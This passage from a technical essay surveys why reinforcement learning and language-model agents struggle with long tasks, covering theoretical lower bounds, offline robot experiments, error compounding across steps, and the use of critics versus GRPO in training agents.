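Like someone trying to open the lock whose switches don't click, the program can't tell whether its early choices are right, even though it knows the whole tree and a good formula for the values exists. This difficulty arises even when nothing is random, and replacing the weighted sum with a neural network doesn't remove it.

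Small changes to the assumptions remove the difficulty. If the formula were exact and the task had no randomness, each ending would give an exact equation for the weights, and a moderate number of attempts would be enough. The program also wouldn't need to search if it could watch an expert take the winning path. Du and colleagues argue that their example isn't unusual, since almost any random choice of descriptions produces it. But random descriptions contain no information about which states are similar, whereas the number of knights on a chessboard helps predict who is winning.

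Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, showed that even an exact formula for the best values can fail when rewards are noisy, even if the program can use a simulator to try any action in any state. In their example, each state offers a huge number of actions, and one hidden action is better than the rest. Near the end of the task, its advantage is exponentially small, so random variation in the final reward hides it. The advantage is large near the start, but the program has to find that action among all the others. The number of simulator calls needed grows exponentially with either the horizon or the length of the descriptions the formula uses, whichever gives the smaller number. Efficient methods exist if the formula fits the values of every policy, including bad ones, which is a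 much stronger condition.

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025), in *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, return to the puzzle that joins 30 smaller ones and requires one critical decision for each at the start. Their program knows the rules and begins with a large set of candidate value functions. After each attempt, it discards the candidates that conflict with the Bellman equation. A failure eliminates only the candidates that rated that exact combination of 30 decisions as winnable, so the program in effect rules out one combination at a time. Hindsight experience replay, a technique for learning which states can be reached from which others, does not help. A logic solver that makes the decisions in the same order does much better, because it deduces a new rule from each failure.

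Like the earlier theorem, this one applies only if the program starts without useful guesses. If each guess were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 30 would be right about once in 24 attempts. Pinon and colleagues expect deep Q-learning and AlphaZero to have the same weakness, but the theorem doesn't establish this because it covers only a specific algorithm.

### Long tasks with few states

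Other theorems suggest that long horizons hardly matter. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) considers tasks with a limited number of states and actions, in which the total reward of an attempt is at most 1. It proves that the number of attempts needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only with a power of the logarithm of the horizon. The method reuses each recorded step to simulate many other policies, but it takes exponential computing time.

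Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient method that needs roughly

```
S·A/ε² + S²·A/ε
```

attempts, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable loss. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, and the horizon appears only in the logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions and an acceptable loss of 0.1, the first term is 40,000 and the second 400,000. The first term alone is about what a program needs for tasks with only one step, and it dominates when the acceptable loss is very small.

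Long tasks are manageable in this setting because the program keeps returning to the same states. A 10,000-step attempt in a world with 100 states gives plenty of practice in at least some of them. In the binary tree, every new step leads to a state that the program has not seen on that path, and the number of states doubles with each level. With 30 levels, S is over a billion, so the formula of Zhang and colleagues also gives an enormous number of attempts. The theorems therefore don't contradict each other:

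| Task | Number of different states | What the program starts with | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | Doubles at every level | The whole tree, and descriptions that allow nearly right values | Exponential in the horizon |
| Noisy task with a hidden best action | Very large, with many actions in each | A simulator, and descriptions that allow exact values | Exponential in the horizon or the description length |
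| Joined puzzles | Doubles with every decision | The rules, but no useful first guess | Doubles with every added puzzle |
| Recurring states | Fixed | The list of states and actions | Grows with a power of the logarithm of the horizon |

Most real tasks lie between these extremes. A long software project almost never returns to exactly the same situation, so the favourable theorems don't cover it, but its situations resemble earlier ones. Whether value learning works depends largely on how well the program recognises these resemblances, and only experiments can measure that.

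### Where a billion recorded steps were not enough

Park and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on the effect of the horizon. They chose four difficult tasks for simulated robots. An arm had to move eight cubes to given places in one task, and press buttons to solve the puzzle Lights Out in two others, with 20 and 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to find its way through a giant maze. The programs learned offline from up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount.

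Park and colleagues removed several other possible causes of failure. The programs received exact positions instead of camera images, and the recordings covered widely varied movements. Four standard methods, one of which only imitated the recordings, generally did well on easier versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons.

None of the four methods solved all the harder tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. On other tasks, success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the amount of data grew. Park and colleagues then made the networks of one of the best methods about 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters. The larger networks did better on some tasks but didn't master any of the hardest, and they sometimes did worse. Changing the network design, learning rate and training length didn't solve the problem either.

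These results come closer to a real ceiling than anything in the game experiments, since neither more data nor larger networks overcame the limit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an even larger network with slower training might have overcome it. Testing this was impractical because their largest networks already took eight days to train.

### Shortening the horizon

Performance improved substantially when Park and colleagues reduced the number of steps over which errors could build up. One way to do this is the multi-step update that MuZero used for Atari games, which adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate of the rest. On a lock with 4,096 states, a 64-step update passes values back 64 times instead of 4,096. With the same data and network size, reducing the number of steps raised the level at which performance flattened on many of the tasks.

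The drawback is that the real rewards depend on what the recorded robot did. If it made a detour during those 64 steps, the program lowers its estimate of the starting state's value, even though a better policy would have avoided the delay. The method works best when the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

Hierarchy also shortens the horizon, by having one policy choose an intermediate goal and a second policy choose the actions to reach it. A task of 1,000 steps can then become 20 choices of goals 50 steps apart. This helps even if the values are perfect, because the right action for a nearby goal is usually easier to learn than the right first action towards a distant one. With eight cubes, the programs needed a hierarchy to succeed at all.

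Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA. A network trained on the recordings proposes several states the robot could reach within a set number of steps. A value function picks the best proposal, and another network imitates the recorded movements that lead there. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, but they didn't master all of them, and in some cases more data made them worse. A two-level hierarchy only reduces the build-up of errors, so longer tasks may need more levels.

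The plateau therefore came from the learning methods, not the tasks or the data. Park and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhang and colleagues as a sign that a full solution may be possible. The theorem is weak evidence for robots, because their positions rarely repeat exactly, but the experiments show there was room to improve.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can destroy information that no algorithm could recover. For example, a program that scores each 50-step stretch only by the rewards within it can't learn that a tool it picked up early will be useful 500 steps later.

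Several newer methods therefore look further ahead without using one fixed interval or a long series of one-step predictions. In *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026), Zheng, Zhan and Yan let the program choose how far ahead to set its next intermediate goal. Their method outperformed fixed-interval methods across 50 tasks in OGBench, the collection Park's tasks came from. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) uses a learned model that predicts the effect of several actions at once. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) predicts future states directly, up to a maximum distance. On long-horizon reasoning tasks in OGBench, this method's average success rate was about 69% higher than that of a method based on recorded sequences, and 38% higher than that of another predictive method. These gains are encouraging,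 although many of the tests come from the same collection of simulated tasks.

### How value learning scales

Value learning doesn't always stall as it did in Park's experiments. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes experiments on simulated control tasks in which the performance of value-based methods followed regular power laws as training resources increased. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined an actor-critic method, in which a critic supplies value estimates while a policy is trained. It used two games with randomly generated levels, the spaceship shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. Results from small training runs accurately predicted the performance of runs with up to 100 times the computation, and the larger runs set a new record in Craftax. Performance was much easier to predict when measured by Elo rating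 than by average score. However, the best network size did not always increase with the amount of computation.

These studies show that value learning can keep improving over a large range of computation. Their results likely differ from Park's partly because a program that plays while it learns gets evidence when an estimate is too high, which fixed recordings cannot provide. The tasks also differ in length and in how often they give rewards, and no study has varied all of these conditions separately.

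Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that the reinforcement-learning algorithms that do best with one amount of data don't necessarily do best with another, and that this had led researchers to incorrect conclusions. It also makes forecasting harder, because the method that does best on a small benchmark may be the first to level off when the data grow a thousandfold.

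## How small errors add up over many steps

Errors in value estimates build up while a program is learning, but mistakes can also build up while it carries out a task, even if it has the right plan and doesn't need to search. A program that gets one step in a hundred wrong will probably make a mistake in a task of a hundred steps, and almost certainly in a task of a thousand. If a single mistake ruins the result, the program will almost always fail at long tasks. This argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on the premises about the tree or scoring, because it applies even when there is only one option at each step.

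### The arithmetic

If a program gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting n steps in a row right is pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success after 100 steps | Success after 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln p. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times as long, although the change from 99% to 99.9% would look minor on a test of single steps. The formula therefore limits how long a task a program with a fixed error rate can manage, but it implies a ceiling on progress only if error rates stop falling.

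Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known proponent of the argument. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. In a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun argued that every token may take the model out of the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying inside it falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. He added that this treats errors as independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". He still held this view in September 2025, telling a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

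LeCun's conclusion is about LLMs. As an alternative, he proposes systems that first search for a good answer in an abstract form, using a learned score for how well an answer fits the question, and then put it into words. Even if he is right about LLMs, his argument does not imply a ceiling for these systems.

### Constant, independent and final errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

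The error rate per token is not constant, since some words matter far more than others. Longer answers are riskier only if they contain more hard steps. For example, a proof with ten hard steps, each with a 5% chance of error, succeeds about 60% of the time whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000 to write.

The chance of an error-free run also depends on whether errors are independent across steps. Suppose half of all runs are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average rate is still 1%, but 57% of runs get through 100 steps without a mistake, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% rate.

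The ability to recover from errors makes the largest difference. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. If a program has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 20% chance per step of returning once it is off, the chance that it is on track is about 95% after 100 steps and still about 95% after a million. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that language models can recover, because a model that writes out its reasoning may reach a wrong answer and then correct it.

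Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in twenty is like this, the chance of success again declines exponentially, but it takes about 1,386 steps to halve instead of 69.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long models can keep carrying out simple steps. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan anything or know any facts.

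In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so the length of the text alone barely reduced their accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone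 to it. One possible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began.

So the error rate isn't constant and errors aren't independent, and here that makes results worse than the formula predicts. But self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it hurts performance on tasks where a model could still recover and doesn't change the chance of a perfect run.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than to continue a text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the history. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that don't reason before answering.

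Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could complete in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, large models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not handle more than six. With reasoning, and a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were never corrected, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order, so this task is less sequential than most long projects. Sinha and colleagues also stress that their results describe current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

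### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, using METR's data. Ord hypothesized that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to the length of task it completes 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

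The constant-failure-rate model predicts that an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% on tasks about one-seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, while the model predicts 19 minutes at 80%. Ord judged by eye that the model's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

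In February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The new curve was

```
S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)
```

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, λ sets the time scale and k the shape. A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a lower k means that the failure rate declines as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a k of 0.6 raises the predicted success rate at four hours from 6% to 20%. But it also shortens the tasks the agent completes 99% of the time from 52 seconds to about 3. METR's curve fits slightly better than this one and gives a 99% figure 20 times as long, so nobody knows how reliable agents are on short tasks.

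The declining failure rate may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose that each extra hour of length halves the success rate on hard tasks and lowers it by 10% on easy ones. With equal numbers of both, overall success is 70% at one hour, 53% at two and 43% at three. The overall failure rate per hour seems to fall from 30% to 24% to 19%, even though the rate for each type is constant.

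Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. A fitted k below 1 is compatible with a rate that falls, stays constant or rises. Zhao therefore gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. The model did 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter chains but only 573 of 800 runs of the longer ones, and most of those 573 went wrong later in the chain. The gap was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

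The longer list of numbers in the prompt was the largest cause for both models. An error rate therefore depends partly on how the task is presented, which suggests giving the model less at a time.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to its extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Single models had been reliable only up to five or six disks.

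MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, since these often come from confused reasoning. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

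```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and the system made every move correctly.

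Voting on single steps is essential because two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly, so the computation needed to vote on whole sequences grows exponentially with their length. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped little when a model carried out many steps in one turn.

The votes must also be right more often than wrong, and their errors must not coincide too often. If a model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, choosing the first answer to lead by three votes yields the right one only 23% of the time, and more votes lower that chance further. In a test on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never made an error at the same step. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

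MAKER refutes the claim that a system built from error-prone parts must fail on long tasks, but it doesn't show that such a system can find the plan itself. The researchers divided the task into steps and put the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to apply a known rule to the current position. Models often suggest this strategy themselves, but it is a famous one. Meyerson and colleagues therefore distinguish executing a plan from the insight needed to find one, and say it is an open question which important problems can be split up this way. They report promising early experiments in which models also voted on how to divide large multiplications.

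### A theorem about reasoning in one long line

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that there is a limit even on tasks without branches. Liao defines decision advantage, ρ, as the probability that the model's current state gives to the right conclusion minus the probability it gives to the wrong one. The theorem assumes that each step shrinks the difference between the states that lead to the two conclusions by at least a fixed factor η, which is below 1. After L steps, the advantage is then at most

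```
ρ₀ · η^L
```

where ρ₀ is the advantage at the start. If ρ₀ is 1 and η is 0.95, the advantage falls below 0.1, or 55% against 45%, after 45 steps.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that every step loses a fixed share of the information. Liao acknowledges that this assumption isn't derived from how language models work. It may not hold, because a transformer can reread everything it has written, as long as the text fits in its context window (the amount it can process at once). If the state includes this text, each step adds information and removes none. The model may still use a long text poorly, as Zhao's experiment suggests, but the size of that effect varies between models and has to be measured.

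Liao's experiments don't test the assumption either. In one, a simulated agent must guess an exact sequence of actions without feedback. Dividing the sequence into parts that the agent can solve separately makes this much easier, but the simulation doesn't include a language model. Liao also describes an experiment in which a simulated agent walks along a line and sometimes steps backwards, but gives no results for it.

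The third experiment used Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o to explore TextWorld, a text-based game. Agents that started a new phase at intervals and avoided repeating moves within a phase visited more rooms than agents that simply continued. But the experiment stored each model's answer for a given room and set of actions and reused it whenever both recurred, so an agent could repeat a loop without any build-up of noise. The experiment also measured exploration, not whether the models' reasoning was correct.

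Liao's theorem applies only to reasoning without backtracking, restarts or outside information, and Liao doesn't claim that long reasoning is impossible. Liao recommends dividing long tasks into segments short enough to stay reliable. Suppose a program with 99% success per step works in segments of 20 steps, checks each segment and repeats it if the check finds an error. If the check catches 95% of faulty segments and never rejects a correct one, the program completes 1,000 steps correctly 57% of the time, compared with 0.004% without checks. If the check catches 99.9%, the program succeeds 99% of the time. In both cases the program repeats only about one segment in five, so repetition adds little work and success depends mainly on how good the check is.

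## Value estimates in language-model agents

An agent that works through a long task in segments must judge each segment before it knows how the task will end. A value function provides these judgments, and AlphaGo Zero learned one from the results of finished games. Developers can train language models similarly on tasks where a program checks the final result. Since 2024, many developers have trained them without a learned value function, though some have recently brought it back for long agent tasks.

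### One reward for thousands of decisions

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy. The state is the text so far, including the output of any tools the model has used, and each action is the next token. An agent fixing a bug, for example, reads files, runs commands and edits the code. The only reward comes at the end, when a test program gives 1 if everything works and 0 if it doesn't. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on software tasks in which one attempt could run to 300 turns and 128,000 tokens.

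Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. But a failed attempt may contain fifty good decisions and one bad one, and training then makes the good decisions less likely too. This noise averages out over many attempts, but slowly. If opening a certain file first raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 attempts with that step and 800 without it before the difference is twice its typical random error. Researchers call the problem of finding out which decisions led to success or failure *credit assignment*.

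Summaries add to the difficulty. When an agent's text no longer fits in the context window, many systems have the model write a summary and continue from it, which developers call context compaction. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) varied only the model that wrote the summaries, and success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, ranged from 49% to 55.5%. A summary that leaves out a file path can ruin an attempt much later. But its effect also depends on everything the agent does afterwards, so, as *RECAP* (2026) points out, the final reward is weak evidence of how good any single summary was.

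### Comparing attempts or training a critic

A success is more informative on a task the model usually fails than on one it nearly always solves. Training methods therefore use the *advantage*, which is the difference between the actual result and the expected result. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected result.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same task several times. The group's average reward serves as the expectation:

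```
A(i) = (R(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.47 and each failed one gets −0.35. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it was part of a good decision or a bad one.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, so two groups in three give no signal. Larger groups help, but they cost more:

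| Success rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method from 2017, trains a critic to estimate the expected final reward at every point in an attempt. It then calculates an advantage for each step from the change in the estimate:

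```
δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))
A(t) = δ(t) + γλ · A(t+1)
```

The first line is the temporal-difference error, and λ sets how much later changes count towards earlier steps, as in TD-Gammon. Suppose the critic gives a coding agent a 40% chance at the start. The agent finds the faulty file, which raises the estimate to 70%, then makes a bad edit, which lowers it to 20%. It submits the result and the tests fail. With γ at 1, the advantages are:

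| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO, one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty file | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.35 |
| Makes a bad edit | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.35 |
| Submits | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.35 |

With λ at 0, finding the file earns credit even though the attempt failed, but if the critic had mistakenly rated the bad edit highly, training would have reinforced that edit too. With λ at 1, PPO compares every estimate with the final result. This limits the damage from a bad critic, but finding the file, which was a good first step, gets part of the blame for the failure.

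A critic trained on successes at other tasks may distinguish better from worse steps in a failed attempt, whereas GRPO can learn from a failed attempt only if another attempt at the same task in its group succeeds. But a critic can't supply successes when every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts include a success only 34% of the time, whether they are at one task or eight different ones.

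### Why critics fell out of use

Early systems that trained chatbots on human ratings commonly used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a critic to estimate future reward. The critic is usually another copy of the language model, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training, according to Hou and colleagues. An inaccurate critic can also make training unstable. GRPO avoids both problems by training without a critic, and it worked very well on mathematics and programming exercises.

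Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured how inaccurate a new critic can be. Working at the Chinese retailer JD.com, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and started the critic from the same weights as the policy. After ten rounds of training, the variance of the critic's errors was still about four times the variance of the results it was predicting. When the model could also run Python code, the ratio was six. Always predicting the average result would have been more accurate. The critic did better than this after 30 to 36 rounds, but the policy had already been learning from its noisy estimates.

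The early noise affected the scores. On problems that the model had to answer in a single text, GRPO led the method with a critic by 11.1 percentage points after 200 training steps and by 1.7 after 500. When the model could use Python, the method with a critic trailed by 6 points after 100 steps but led by 1.4 after 500. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. For a single written solution, the group average is already a good estimate of the expected result, so a critic adds little. An attempt with tools may include an early plan, a program run and a later mistake, and a critic can assign a different value to each.

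These results support doubts that critics help with ordinary reasoning problems. The evidence that critics help with tool use is weaker, since a lead of 1.4 points on 90 exam problems is small.

Bai and colleagues point out that a critic can lower its average error just by learning which tasks are easy, even if it gives the same value to a good and a bad attempt at the same task. They therefore start training with groups of attempts at each task and teach the critic to predict how far each attempt will differ from its group's average. Once the critic is accurate enough, they switch to single attempts.

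### Repairs for long reasoning

VinePPO replaces the critic, a second network that estimates value, with sampling. It restarts the model several times from a partial solution and uses the share of successful continuations as the value. If three of nine continuations succeed, the estimated value is one third. This method requires many extra continuations, and using it with an agent would also require restoring the files and programs the agent was working with.

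Two other methods from 2025 kept the critic. Li and colleagues describe VC-PPO as training the critic before reinforcement learning begins and changing how PPO calculates advantages. They credit VAPO with showing that training with a critic can be strong and stable on reasoning tasks. VAPO also adjusts λ to the length of the answer, l:

```
λ = 1 − 1 / (α · l)
```

With a fixed λ of 0.95, the weight of the final result would fall to 0.6% of its full value 100 tokens before the end, so most of a long answer would depend on the critic alone. Hou's and Li's groups both set α to 1.5, which gives a λ of 0.99993 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The final result then has about half its full weight at the first token.

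### The return of the critic in GLM-5.2

The Chinese developer Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but used a critic for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters released in June 2026. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai made the change because the tasks were long. Its team had divided attempts into pieces and couldn't easily average the pieces across a group. Hou's and Li's groups, whose lead researchers worked on the methods as interns at Z.ai, describe the training.

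Hou and colleagues also wanted to avoid waiting for slow attempts. Some attempts at a long task take far longer than others, and GRPO can't use any of them until the slowest in the group is done. By then, the developers have updated the model several times, so the attempts that finished early come from an outdated version. Hou and colleagues make only one attempt at each task and train on it as soon as it ends. There is no group to compare it with, so the critic has to estimate the expected reward.

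To get a reliable critic, they trained it in advance on a large amount of data and updated it twice for every policy update. They kept its attention layers fixed because training them had caused instability. When comparing successive estimates, they skipped text that came from tools, since the model had not written it. They also set λ to 1 when training the critic, so it learned from final results instead of its own later estimates. This avoids the build-up of errors that made value learning fail in Park's robot tasks.

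Hou and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | Single attempts with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 80.4% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 53.3% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 53.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 23.0% | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Both methods in the table ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. Without this safeguard, GRPO's performance collapsed after about 160 training steps and VAPO's after about 90, so VAPO's critic alone did not keep training stable. With the safeguard, the two methods performed similarly for the first 400 steps, but their performance differed after that.

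The critic may not account for all the gains, because the new method also trained on fresher attempts and on 128 different tasks per batch instead of 16. Another of Hou's experiments tests the critic more directly by keeping the single attempts but replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on the same task. The model then scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, hardly different from the starting model. Training on single attempts therefore needed a good critic. This experiment doesn't show how much a critic would add to training in groups.

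Li and colleagues adapted the method to attempts split into segments by summaries. Training on each segment as though the final reward came at its end makes an early decision seem much closer to the result than it was. The researchers therefore multiply the advantages in a segment by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. The same final reward trains the model both to write summaries and to do the task. For GLM-4.5-Air, an earlier Z.ai model, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 59.8% with summaries alone to 66.4% with this training. *RECAP* proposes an additional training signal that rates the effect of each summary directly.

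Developers can also train on long tasks without a critic. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search the web, using groups of 16 attempts. Another language model graded the answers on a five-point scale, and answers with some merit earned a small bonus for each search or other tool call, up to 30 calls. Attempts in a group could therefore earn different rewards even if none was fully correct, so fewer groups provided no training signal. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 59.8% on one benchmark and from 36.4% to 38.5% on another. This approach needs a grader that can give sensible partial credit.

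### Scoring steps by how good they look

Developers can also reward individual steps. A *process reward model* is a network trained to rate each step of a solution, for example by judging whether each line of a proof is correct. It learns from step labels provided by people or other models, while a critic can learn from final results alone. Its ratings also differ from a critic's, because a correct but useless line should get a good rating even though it does not make the proof more likely to succeed.

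Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, examine what happens when an agent chooses each step by a score of this kind. They argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models amounts to such a policy, and they prove that it can do arbitrarily badly. Their example has two branches:

1. At the start, the agent can choose *a* or *b*. Neither gives an immediate reward, but *a* has the higher step score.
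2. After *a*, the only available action ends the task with a reward of 0.
3. After *b*, the only available action ends the task with a reward of M, which can be any positive number.

The agent chooses *a* and loses M. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring branches, doesn't solve the problem. If it keeps ten branches, it drops the good one when eleven dead ends score higher. Looking one step past each option reveals the reward and solves this example.

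Wang and colleagues don't assume that the score predicts future reward, and their proof depends on a score that doesn't. A correct value function would score *b* at M and *a* at 0. An agent using it could choose step by step and still play perfectly, as a player with the right values can in the counter game. The theorem therefore shows that locally plausible steps can lead to the wrong branch, but not that a language model's preferences fail to reflect future reward. Training on final results is meant to make them reflect it.

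A fixed amount of lookahead can fail for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues prove that a program which looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and counts everything beyond that as zero, can lose at least

```
largest single reward × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋
```

where the brackets mean rounding down. With three steps of lookahead in a task of 101 steps, the loss can reach 25 times the largest reward. A good estimate of the value at the point where the search stops would avoid this.

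### What happened when agents looked ahead

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They made sure that each question had a path to the answer, and they added traps, which were high-scoring first steps that led to poor results.

| Method | Chose the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
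|---|---|---|
| Best-looking step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, a method developed by Wang and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate three-step sequences, and a language model compares them. The agent takes only the first step of the best sequence before searching again. When Wang and colleagues forced the agent to start with a correct step, the other methods did as well as FLARE, so the early choice accounted for most of the difference.

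FLARE raised average accuracy on the hardest set of questions from 59.8% to 71.8% across four language models and two agent systems. In one of the systems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.9% with FLARE, compared with 68.6% for the much larger GPT-4o without it. But these models came out in 2024 and had no training in long reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about current models that check their work and backtrack.

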